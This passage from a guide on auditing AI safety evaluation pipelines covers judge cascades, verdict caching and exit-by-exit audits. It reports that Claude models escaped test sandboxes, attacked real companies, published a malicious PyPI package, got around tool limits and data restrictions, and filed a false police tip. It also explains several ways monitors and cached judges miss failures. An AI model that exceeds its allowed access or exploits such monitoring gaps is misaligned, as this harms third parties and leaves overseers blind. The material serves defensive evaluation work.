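A cascade works well for tracking average quality or comparing versions of a model when failures are common. If 30% of runs fail, losing one point of accuracy can hide at most a thirtieth of the failures. A cascade is also good for finding examples of failures. A failure that the expensive judge confirms and a person has read is real even if the cascade missed others, and the number of such failures is a lower bound on the total.

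To use a cascade to claim that a kind of failure is rare or absent, the evaluator needs to know the first judge's recall on that kind of failure, measured on runs that people have labelled. The second judge should be right on a good share of the failures that the first one gets wrong. The evaluator should set the threshold based on recall, separately for each type of task. In simulations by Li and colleagues with about 100 labelled pairs, one shared threshold lost more than two points of accuracy about 5% of the time under their stricter rule, compared with 0.6% of the time for separate thresholds.

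Since the first stage costs so little, an evaluator can afford to let it flag far too many runs. At the prices Li and colleagues paid, judging 10,000 runs with GPT-6 would cost about $122. A cascade that sends 200 of them to GPT-6 costs about $3, and one that sends 2,000 costs about $25. If 100 of the 10,000 runs are failures, at least 1,900 of those 2,000 flags would be false alarms. GPT-6 can dismiss those, but it can't correct a failure that the cheap judge cleared.

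## Anthropic's search of its own evaluation transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic used a cascade to search about 481 million of its own transcripts for cases in which a Claude model had attacked real computer systems during testing. It did so because an earlier, faster search had missed one.

### The July search

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cyber evaluations. It described the results in a July 30 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

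In each case, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the environments. Neither company knew that the model had access.

As in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, nobody could tell from the score whether the model had attacked an outsider while attempting the task. The affected organisations didn't raise the alarm either. Anthropic reached two of the three before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

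Anthropic's routine checks were also limited. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. A random 10% sample would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs now known to contain an attack.

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the search began, found three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days after that. The table also includes the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

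| Model | Runs | What the model did | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which 15 real systems installed | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application | July |
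| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | August |

### The transcripts that the first search missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) explains how the company missed the fourth incident. The July scan had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, instead of a program that goes through every transcript. Anthropic says it chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

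The search missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation. One contained the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026. The earliest of the other three was from April.

The July report did not mention the agentic search. It gave the number of runs reviewed, and a reader could easily have assumed that these were all the runs with possible internet access. Coverage looked complete because it was measured only against the selected runs. The selection also depended on Anthropic's beliefs about which environments could reach the internet, and a mistaken belief about this had led to the incidents.

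There is a good case for searching quickly first, because three organisations had compromised systems, at least two of them didn't know it, and a slower, more complete search would have delayed the warning. The fast search found examples but was weak evidence that there were no others. Anthropic did say in July that the report reflected its current understanding and that it would publish updates.

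The hurry also affected how Anthropic interpreted its findings. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic now says it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Runs that the July search had missed were found by chance, when someone needed the transcripts for another purpose. An evaluator can look for missed runs deliberately, for example by checking the list of searched transcripts against billing records for the model's API.

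### A wider search in two stages

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which published the July report, as well as many non-cyber evaluations, training environments, and the logs of subagents (helper agents that another agent starts).

The search had two stages:

1. An address scan looked through all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%.
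2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the same four incidents again, and no other cases of similar or worse severity.

The address scan reduced the amount Claude had to read by a factor of about 52, which matters because agent transcripts can be very long. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run.

This design is better than many cascades because the address scan only had to find addresses, which an attack over the internet nearly always involves. It did not have to recognise harm, which a judge that uses little compute can easily get wrong. The new search also avoided the main weakness of the July search, which depended on someone knowing which environments were online.

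### What the wider search could still miss

The search covered 481 million transcripts and could not find incidents in any others. Anthropic included many of its non-cyber evaluations, but does not say it included all of them. A developer that searches only its own records could also miss incidents at other testing organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions through its own security monitoring, and Anthropic's September report leaves that incident for a separate assessment.

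An incident could also lack the signs that the address scan looked for. A tool might contact an outside server without printing the address, or a log might keep only part of the tool's output. Network logs would be a useful second source because they record the connection itself. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed those logs more thoroughly. (The scan was also never going to find harm that stays inside a sandbox, such as an agent deleting evidence of its own mistake, unless the transcript happened to contain an address.)

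Claude may have misjudged some of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed. If it wrongly flagged even one in 10,000, people would have to read through 920 false alarms to find seven real cases. Evaluators therefore have a reason to make the reviewing model strict about what it flags, which raises the risk of missing real cases.

Anthropic separately ran one of its existing monitoring systems, which also uses Claude, on the three incidents from July. The system would have flagged two of them but would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. The wider search did find that incident, so the two systems are not equivalent, but the test shows that a review by Claude can miss a serious case even when it has the transcript.

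People can also wrongly dismiss a case after a model has flagged it. Anthropic reviewed its training environments and found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, according to its August post.

Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that had only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after studying these incidents, so the search may be better at finding them than at finding an unfamiliar kind.

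The result also covers only cases "of similar or worse severity", so it doesn't rule out milder ones. Anthropic published several milder cases a month later.

### Checking the transcripts that nobody flagged

The address scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. In its description of the search, Anthropic does not mention checking any of them. Without such a check, the search does not directly measure how many incidents the scan missed.

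A small random check would not have settled the question. As a hypothetical, suppose that staff had read 3,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and found no incidents. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share with an incident would be 0.1%:

0.001 × 471.8 million ≈ 470,000 transcripts

The true number is almost certainly far smaller, since most of these transcripts presumably come from runs that never accessed the internet, but the check itself could not show that the number is smaller. Lowering the upper limit to ten transcripts would require checking more than 100 million.

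Reading a sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would still be a worthwhile test of the address scan, because a serious bug might leave many online runs unflagged. If even 1% of the unflagged transcripts showed internet access, the sample would contain about 30 such transcripts.

It would make more sense to look for further incidents where they are most likely. All four occurred in cyber evaluations that the same partner had built. Suppose that 30,000 (an invented number) of the unflagged transcripts came from that partner's environments. If staff checked a random 3,000 of those and found no incidents, they could estimate that the group contained at most about 30. Staff could also have Claude read all 30,000, which would add little to the 9.2 million it had already reviewed. Neither check would cover the other environments.

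### A false police tip found 72 days later

On October 9, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around data restrictions, and using URL shorteners to avoid a tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cyber incidents.

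In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip through the form. According to the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude submitted the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

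The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. That limited the damage but also made it unlikely that anyone outside Anthropic would notice.

Neither news report explains why Anthropic took so long to find the tip. Anthropic reviews only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, so this run may have gone unread, although no public statement connects the sampling to the delay. Anthropic's instructions banned actions such as logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, so an automated check for breaches might have found nothing wrong.

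The dates also raise a question about the wider search, whose results Anthropic published almost three weeks before it discovered the tip. The run used live web pages, so its transcript very probably contained web addresses. If it was among the 481 million, the address scan should have flagged it and Claude should have reviewed it. The published dates don't show whether the transcript was outside the set, Claude read it but didn't consider it serious enough, or Claude missed the problem entirely.

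Looking for internet access was a poor way to single out this kind of failure. In the cyber evaluations, an outside address was a sign that something had gone wrong. But when a test deliberately sends a model to random web pages, every run contains an outside address, so the reviewing model has to judge whether each action on the page was acceptable.

### What Anthropic changed, and METR's role

Anthropic's main change was to monitor evaluations as they run instead of relying on a later search. It built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier detects one of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluations that run with the classifier no longer depend on choosing which transcripts to search afterwards, but they do depend on its recall, as they would with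 any other judge. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, which is useful evidence about those cases but weaker evidence about new ones.

Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to verifying before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirming that the challenge can be solved, stating which systems are in scope, and monitoring runs as they happen. Checking that a challenge is solvable may prevent some incidents, because agents often look for another route when the intended target is unreachable.

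Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a cyber exercise that mixes signs of simulation and reality and has no solution within its scope. Before the incidents, the company had never tested models on such an exercise, so its tests could not have shown how a model would behave in one.

After the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Under this strict measure, the evaluations may miss behaviour that appears only when a model has access to the real internet.

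METR's role is to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic says their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The access to other transcripts is especially valuable because METR could check some that Anthropic's searches never flagged. However, Anthropic describes the task as an investigation of the known incidents, not a repeat of the search.

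## Reusing cached verdicts

Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts takes a lot of compute, and so does regrading a benchmark whenever a developer changes a model or a script. Many prompts and answers recur word for word, so evaluators often store old replies in a *cache* and reuse them. The *cache key* is the set of inputs that the program compares to decide whether a stored reply fits. If they all match, the program returns the old reply instead of calling the model, even if something outside the key has changed.

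An evaluator can cache the target model's answers, the judge's verdicts, or both. LatticeFlow AI's *Caching* describes a product that stores the results of whole tasks and reuses them in later evaluations by default. Some caches also reuse a stored reply when a new text only resembles an earlier one. Every run still gets a verdict, so coverage can be 100% even if many verdicts are out of date.

### What Inspect's cache key contains

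The UK AI Security Institute's *Caching* lists five inputs in Inspect's cache key: the model's name and web address, the message history, the attempt number, settings such as temperature, and the available tools. Stored replies expire after a week by default, but the evaluator can choose another period or keep them forever. An example scorer in *Inspect*, the institute's general guide to the framework, calls its judge through the same function that generates ordinary answers, so these rules can apply to verdicts too.

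| What changes | Does Inspect call the model again? |
|---|---|
| Judge version | Only if the model name specifies the version |
| Grading policy | Yes if the policy is in the judge's prompt, no if the provider changes a policy or filter on its own side |
| System prompt | Yes, because it is part of the message history |
| Tool environment | Yes if the list of tools changes, but a change inside the sandbox counts only once it alters the text the model reads |
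| Repeat number | Yes by default, no if the evaluator turns off separate caching for each attempt |

The judge's version is easy to get wrong because many model names are aliases. The name "gpt-5.5" may refer to a newer version next month, but the cache key will still match verdicts from the older one. The institute recommends using a model name that includes the version's date.

Caching can also hide the effect of a change to the sandbox. Suppose an evaluator repairs a broken server in a hacking test and repeats a cached run. Inspect returns the model's old first command, and the sandbox executes it. If the output differs from last time, the message history no longer matches the cache, so the model has to generate a new response. But if the old run never touched the broken server, the whole run may replay unchanged, even though a new attempt might have attacked the repaired server successfully.

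### Verdicts that outlast the judge

Suppose two target models both fail in 10% of their runs. An evaluator graded the first model last month, when the judge caught 90% of failures. The provider has since updated the judge, and it now catches 60%. If the evaluator reuses the first model's cached verdicts and grades the second model today, the reported failure rates are 9% and 6%, and the second model looks a third safer only because the judge changed.

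Perspective API is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without letting researchers stay on a fixed version, and didn't announce every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old texts with the same service. In a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the answers of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard that had kept each model's scores from when that model was added. The main toxicity result changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

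Most of the old scores were higher than the new ones, so they made models look more toxic, but mixing old and new scores could make models look less toxic. Researchers usually report a model's toxicity separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and they often reuse the published labels for the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the answers, the models looked less toxic than when they rescored the prompts as well. The old "toxic" group presumably included many prompts that the new version scored as mild, and these drew milder answers.

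Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to use it to check an old score or grade a new model by the same standard. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how the classifier behaved.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed target model

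If the reported failure rate falls, the target model may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell these apart, using a fixed set of answers called *anchors*:

1. People grade the anchors before monitoring starts. The judge grades them too, and the program records the average gap between the judge and the people.
2. During monitoring, the current judge regrades one randomly chosen anchor for every five new answers.
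3. A statistical test raises an alarm if the gap moves in either direction. The target model can't cause this alarm, because the anchors never change.
4. Another test raises an alarm if the scores on new answers fall. The program attributes the fall to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or within the next 300 answers, and otherwise to the target model.

Li tested this on quality ratings, with 60 simulated streams of chat answers and 60 of summaries. With 200 anchors, the method detected a change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 streams of chat answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, typically after about 500 new answers. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four of the 60 streams for each kind of text.

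The program never attributed this change to the target model, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the test on new answers detects only falling scores. A stricter grading prompt, which lowered scores, was a harder case. The program correctly identified a changed judge in 110 of 120 streams of chat answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams, the answers had also become worse. The program reports only the judge's change in such cases, so the evaluator has to check the target model again.

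The experiment also shows why a stable average doesn't justify keeping old verdicts. Switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash moved the average score on each criterion by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two judges gave exactly the same score to only 63% to 84% of the answers, depending on the criterion. (These are two separately named models, so the differences may be larger than those from an update under a single name.)

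A cache can disable the method. If the judge's name is an alias, the model behind it can change while the cache key still matches. Each anchor then returns its old verdict, so the gap doesn't change and the alarm doesn't go off. The anchors need fresh verdicts even if the evaluator caches everything else. The choice of anchors also matters. Li acknowledges that the method is less sensitive to a judge that has changed on only one subject, and a set of mostly harmless anchors would reveal little about whether a judge had stopped recognising malware.

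### Ten attempts that return one stored answer

*Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design, used in the programming framework LangChain, that stores one reply for each prompt. If an evaluator sends the same prompt ten times, the model answers once and the cache returns that reply the other nine times.

Suppose the target model fails in 10% of its attempts at an item. Ten fresh attempts have a 65% chance of showing at least one failure. If the cache returns the first answer all ten times, the chance is only 10%, and any failure appears ten times. An evaluator who mistakes ten cached safe answers for separate attempts would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 26%, when a single safe answer only supports a limit of 95%.

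Inspect includes the attempt number in the cache key, so repeated attempts within an evaluation don't reuse the same cached answer. However, an evaluator who runs five attempts today and repeats the evaluation tomorrow for five more will get the same five answers, because both batches are numbered one to five. Inspect allows evaluators to prevent this by adding a different label to the key for each batch.

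Dai and colleagues built a cache called Mnimi that stores a sequence of separate replies for each prompt. The programmer specifies whether a request replays the sequence or continues it. In their example, a model has picked the numbers 131 and 561. A replay returns those two numbers, while a request for independent replies skips them and gets two new numbers from the model.

The same problem affects verdicts. Suppose a judge misses a given failure 30% of the time, independently at each grading. The chance that it misses the failure five times running is:

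0.3⁵ = 0.24%

If the first verdict is a miss and is cached, the other four gradings return the same miss, so all five together still have a 30% chance of missing the failure.

Regrading helps much less with real judges, because their mistakes aren't independent. A judge that overlooks a subtle piece of malware, or reads the policy too narrowly, will probably do the same next time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often four judges changed their verdicts when they repeatedly compared the same pairs of answers, with the model version fixed and the randomness set to zero. The chance that two gradings of the same pair disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

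Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 5,000 comparisons from the Arena-Hard benchmark ten times each and gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of them. On the other 12.5%, two gradings of the same comparison disagreed about 40% of the time.

Suppose that out of 100 failures, a judge always misses 24, always catches 64, and misses the other 12 half of the time. Its average miss rate is again 30%. If the evaluator grades each failure five times and counts it as found if any grading catches it, about 24 failures still go unfound, compared with an expected 0.24 if the judge's mistakes were independent and 30 if the evaluator reuses cached verdicts. Caching therefore hides about six more failures than regrading does, but finding the 24 that the judge always misses requires a different judge or a person.

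Ayyagari studied verdicts on which of two answers was better, and safety verdicts may be more or less stable. The flip rates are also lower limits, because the cloud provider may have returned some verdicts from its own cache. Differences in caching could explain part of the gap between the judges. A judge whose verdicts come from a cache looks perfectly consistent, so Ayyagari advises evaluators to "defeat provider-side caching" before measuring consistency.

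Changes in a judge's verdicts matter less for averages than for rare failures. The five models Gemini ranked highest were the same in all ten gradings, although the top three or top five changed for the two noisier Claude judges. If a safety evaluation has only one failure and the judge's verdict on that run varies, the cached verdict may determine whether the reported failure rate is zero.

### Errors stored as verdicts

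Suppose the judge's provider has an outage, and the grading script receives an empty reply and records "safe" by default. Without a cache, the next evaluation would probably correct the mistake. If the script caches the default verdict, every later evaluation with the same key also returns "safe".

A random outage that turned 2% of all verdicts into "safe" would do little damage, since a true failure rate of 4% would appear as 3.92%. Refusals by the judge are more dangerous because they may occur mainly on harmful answers. If the cache never expires, those answers would keep their default verdict of "safe" even after the provider relaxed its filter.

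*Response Cache*, the caching documentation for the evaluation framework lmms-eval, describes a check that rejects missing and empty replies before they enter the cache. This protects against outages and blank refusals, but the check would presumably still accept a refusal written in words, a reply that broke off before the verdict, or a "safe" that a script had already filled in.

Storing the judge's full reply is safer than storing only the verdict a script extracted from it. Inspect caches what the model wrote, so the evaluator can fix the script and rerun it on the old replies. A cache of finished labels would have preserved the mistake in Aamir and Bin Adil's script, which recorded every wrong answer as right. Caching whole task results carries a similar risk if the tool doesn't detect changes to the scoring code. LatticeFlow AI offers a setting that ignores the old results and stores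 new ones, but the evaluator has to know that it's needed.

### When a similar text inherits the verdict

A *semantic cache* can reuse a stored reply even when a new text doesn't exactly match the stored one. It converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The program reuses the reply if the two embeddings are close enough.

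Two nearly identical texts can deserve opposite safety verdicts. Suppose two agents produce 20-page transcripts that differ in one command. One agent reads a log file, and the other deletes it to hide a mistake. The transcripts' embeddings could be almost the same, and a cache that matches by embedding would then reuse the first agent's "safe" verdict for the second.

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, a system meant to make semantic caching more reliable for assistants and search engines that keep a collection of carefully checked answers. If a new question's similarity to a stored one meets a high threshold, Krites returns the stored answer immediately. If the similarity falls just below the threshold, the user gets a reply by the usual route, and a language model checks in the background whether the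 stored answer would also have suited the new question. If so, Krites uses the stored answer when that question or a close paraphrase comes up again.

The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.5 as the checker on 100 borderline pairs, and it agreed with human labels on 99 of them. This is encouraging for ordinary questions such as whether a dog can eat honey, which is one of their examples. There are several reasons why it doesn't settle the matter for safety verdicts:

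- Krites checks only the borderline pairs and accepts anything above the threshold without a check. Two transcripts that differ in one command would probably be above it.
- The checker decided whether an old answer suited a new question. A safety evaluator would need to know whether the verdict on one answer also holds for another answer.
- The pairs came from everyday chat and search queries. Nobody had chosen them to differ in a small but dangerous detail.
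- Agreement on 99 of 100 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. As with a cascade, high agreement can also hide poor recall if people rejected only a few of the pairs.

The larger experiments by Singh and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they used the benchmarks' own labels to simulate a perfect checker. The similarity thresholds in those experiments came from earlier work and had an error rate of roughly 1% to 2%. That rate may be acceptable in a search engine, but it is higher than many of the failure rates that safety evaluators need to detect.

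Checking every match with a language model would be safer, but it would remove much of the compute saving because the checker would read both the old answer and the new one, while an ordinary judge reads only the new one.

### The case for caching

There appears to be no published case in which a cached verdict hid a failure in an actual safety evaluation, and no estimate of how often this happens. The Perspective API studies come closest, but they concern stored toxicity scores, and most of the outdated scores made models look worse. The other problems follow from how caches work, so they can occur, but nobody seems to have measured them in safety testing.

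Dai and colleagues added the Mnimi cache to a program that repairs ambiguous descriptions of coding problems. On 100 problems, the original run cost $1.10, and replaying it cost nothing and gave identical results. When they doubled the number of programs generated per description from 20 to 40, the cache cut the cost from $1.68 to $0.84, because the model only had to write the 20 new ones. Halving the cost of a set of long agent runs could save thousands of dollars.

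Replaying stored answers also makes some experiments more informative. Ayyagari generated every answer once and gave the judges the same copies each time, so any change in a verdict had to come from the grading. An evaluator comparing two judge prompts should do the same, since new answers would add differences unrelated to the prompts. The UK AI Security Institute likewise suggests caching model outputs while developing a scorer.

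Stored records become more valuable when a company withdraws a judge. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeArena* that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several benchmarks have used as their judge. Their framework caches the tested models' answers and saves each evaluation's verdicts with the judge's name, the prompt settings, the software versions and the date. Readers can then see which judge produced a verdict, even if that judge is no longer available.

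Evaluators can also save money while still having the judge grade every answer afresh. A judge often reads the same long grading policy before each answer, and some providers can store their processing of that policy and reuse it. With Anthropic's models, storing text this way costs about 25% more than ordinary input, and each later use costs 90% less. In one example from the institute, 11,442 of 13,175 input tokens came from the provider's store, which would reduce the cost of the input by about 75%.

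## Auditing a pipeline for outcomes it cannot report

Most pipelines combine several shortcuts, so an evaluator who checks only the cache or only the low-compute judge won't learn what the whole pipeline misses. To audit the pipeline, the evaluator traces runs from start to finish and, at each point where a run can drop out, checks whether a failure in that run could still show up in the result.

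In a hypothetical example, an evaluator plans 10,000 runs, but 300 break and 200 finish without receiving a verdict. A low-compute judge clears 8,500 of the remaining 9,500 as safe and sends the other 1,000 to a high-compute judge, which confirms 50 failures. The evaluator divides 50 by 9,500 and reports a failure rate of 0.53%. The true rate is probably about three times as high, and the evaluator can find this out by reading 600 transcripts.

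### List every exit

The evaluator first lists every rule that can remove a run or settle its verdict early, using only the code and the settings.

| Exit | Can a failure that leaves here still reach the result? |
|---|---|
| The item is not in the chosen subset | No |
| The run breaks | Only if the pipeline grades the partial transcript |
| The run reaches a token or step limit | Only if the harm came before the limit |
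| A filter removes apparent refusals | No, even if the answer was harmful and only looked like a refusal |
| The cheap judge clears the run | No |
| The judge refuses, or the script can't parse its reply | Only if another judge or a person grades the run |
| The cache returns an old verdict | Only if the old verdict was "unsafe" |

Even when a run stays in the pipeline, a failure can also disappear if the judge doesn't receive the part of the transcript that contains it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found a fault of this kind in their own code. They altered benchmark questions to test whether models' scores changed. One alteration wrote a new label style into a data field, but the scorer built its prompts with separate code that ignored the field. On two benchmarks, every supposedly altered prompt that reached the scorer was identical to the original. An earlier check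 had found almost no unchanged prompts because it tested another part of the program, which did read the field.

The evaluator therefore has to look at the exact text the judge receives. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes tests that do this without calling a judge. They use a recording stub, a small program that takes the judge's place and saves whatever the pipeline sends it.

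### Reconcile the counts

Next, the evaluator accounts for every planned run. In the example, 300 runs broke, 200 produced no verdict, 8,500 were cleared, 950 were escalated and dismissed, and 50 were confirmed as failures, which adds up to 10,000. The evaluator has to take the total from the original plan (items × attempts), because a log can't include a run that never started.

Changing the denominator doesn't repair the rate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, scored identical predictions over only the valid answers and then over all answers to show how dropping invalid answers inflates accuracy. But in a test for failures, dividing by all planned runs treats every lost run as safe, which lowers the example's rate from 0.53% to 0.50%.

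Breaking the losses down by model, type of item and cause is more useful. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested how agents describe a tool that returns faulty data, and excluded 84 of its 480 runs. One test condition accounted for 37 of the excluded runs, and none of the 84 came from the GPT models. The Llama models tended to retry endlessly when they met an unfamiliar error code. The study's conclusion that the exclusions don't distort its comparison between models is doubtful, because it compares complete GPT results with Llama results that omit the runs in which those models got stuck.

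Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend checking that every combination of model and test has the same number of runs. The guide is a joint effort by the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and others. In its worked example, they keep only the completed runs, which leaves 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 hacking challenges. If every model attempted every challenge, there are 60 combinations, and they can't all have the same number of runs because 1,247 isn't a multiple of 60. The example is only meant to illustrate the software, but a similar mismatch in a real evaluation should prompt a search for the missing runs.

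Keeping only completed runs also removes any in which the model broke its own environment, which is risky when the purpose is to find misbehaviour. Dubois and colleagues say that whether to exclude such runs should depend on the goal of the analysis.

### Send known positives through every path

A *known positive* is a run that the evaluator knows contains a failure and uses to test whether the pipeline reports it. The version that needs the least compute uses stubs again. If each judge is replaced with a stub that answers "unsafe" to everything, the result should show 10,000 failures. In the example it would show 9,500, which reveals the gap even if nobody has reconciled the counts. A stub that returns a provider's refusal marker shows what the pipeline does when a judge declines to grade.

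The evaluator then restores the real judges and feeds in prepared transcripts, including some that are likely to take an unusual path:

- The agent deletes a log and then kills its own container.
- The answer contains material that the judge's provider is likely to block.
- The answer opens with a refusal and complies later, or turns harmful only near the end.
- The model fails in one of five attempts at an item, and the judge's reply to that attempt is unreadable.
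- The transcript differs in one command from an earlier one with a cached "safe" verdict.

The prepared transcripts should pass through the same filters and length limits as ordinary ones. Finished transcripts can't test limits that apply during generation, so the evaluator also needs a scripted model that misbehaves at a chosen step.

*EnvOS* (2026), a system for evaluating agents that operate a computer, was tested this way on 26 deliberately corrupted runs and ten sound ones. The full pipeline accepted all ten sound runs, rejected or flagged 24 of the corrupted ones and gave no verdict on the other two. A separate scorer counted nine of the corrupted runs as clean. It didn't read fields such as the reason a run had stopped or the infrastructure errors in the log. A pipeline that averages only the available verdicts would have dropped the two runs that had none.

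Each known positive needs a clean twin, which is the same run without the failure. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that read only the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of faulty runs, depending on the fault. These faults had left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text for each clean twin and could not tell the faulty runs from the clean ones. A second judge, built on the same model but given every step, flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones.

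The evaluator also has to test the judge on cases where there is nothing to find, since a judge that marks everything as unsafe will catch every known positive. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two identical answers and asked which was better. (Dark current is the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness.) Two judges never picked a winner in 102 such pairs, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.9%.

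A judge that calls everything a tie would also pass a test on identical answers, so Usami and colleagues added 102 comparisons in which one answer was better. The judge Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 82% of the time under neutral instructions and 59% under stricter ones, mostly because it declared many more ties. It scored perfectly on identical answers under both sets of instructions.

Blank answers need a separate test because a broken run may pass an empty answer to the judge. Llama-3.1-8B correctly called all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text a tie, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of identical blank answers. Those 80 pairs were only two prompts repeated 40 times each, so the result is weak evidence about blank inputs in general.

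Testing a pipeline on a handful of known failures can reveal that it is unable to report failures of that kind, but is not enough to show that it reports them reliably. Even if the pipeline reports 20 out of 20 known failures, it could still be missing up to 14% of failures of that kind.

### Check a random sample from each exit

Auditors can use known positives to find out what can go wrong, and a random sample of runs to estimate how often it did. In the example, people read 500 of the 8,500 cleared runs and find three failures, then read 100 of the 500 lost runs and find ten.

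Adding these 13 failures to the 50 and dividing by the 1,600 runs that either the expensive judge or a person examined would give 3.9%, which is far too high. The examined runs include a fifth of the lost runs but only a seventeenth of the cleared ones. Each failure has to count in inverse proportion to the chance that its run was in the sample:

estimated failures = 50 + 3 × (8,500 ÷ 500) + 10 × (500 ÷ 100) = 50 + 51 + 50 = 151

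The estimated rate is 151 in 10,000, or about 1.5%. The pipeline found only a third of the failures.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the uncertainty of such an estimate. For each group, the evaluator calculates the following, then adds up the results and takes the square root:

(group's share of all runs)² × (1 − share of the group checked) × p(1 − p) ÷ number checked

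Here p is the failure rate found in the group. (The paper's formula uses a slightly larger value than p(1 − p).) The cleared runs contribute about four times as much as the lost runs, and the standard error is 0.32 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is therefore 1.5% ± 0.6 percentage points.

That interval is unreliable because the sample contains only three failures. Exact limits put the failure rate between 0.12% and 1.74% among the cleared runs and between 4.9% and 17.6% among the lost ones. Combining them gives an overall rate between roughly 1.0% and 2.6%, and even the lower end is almost twice the reported rate.

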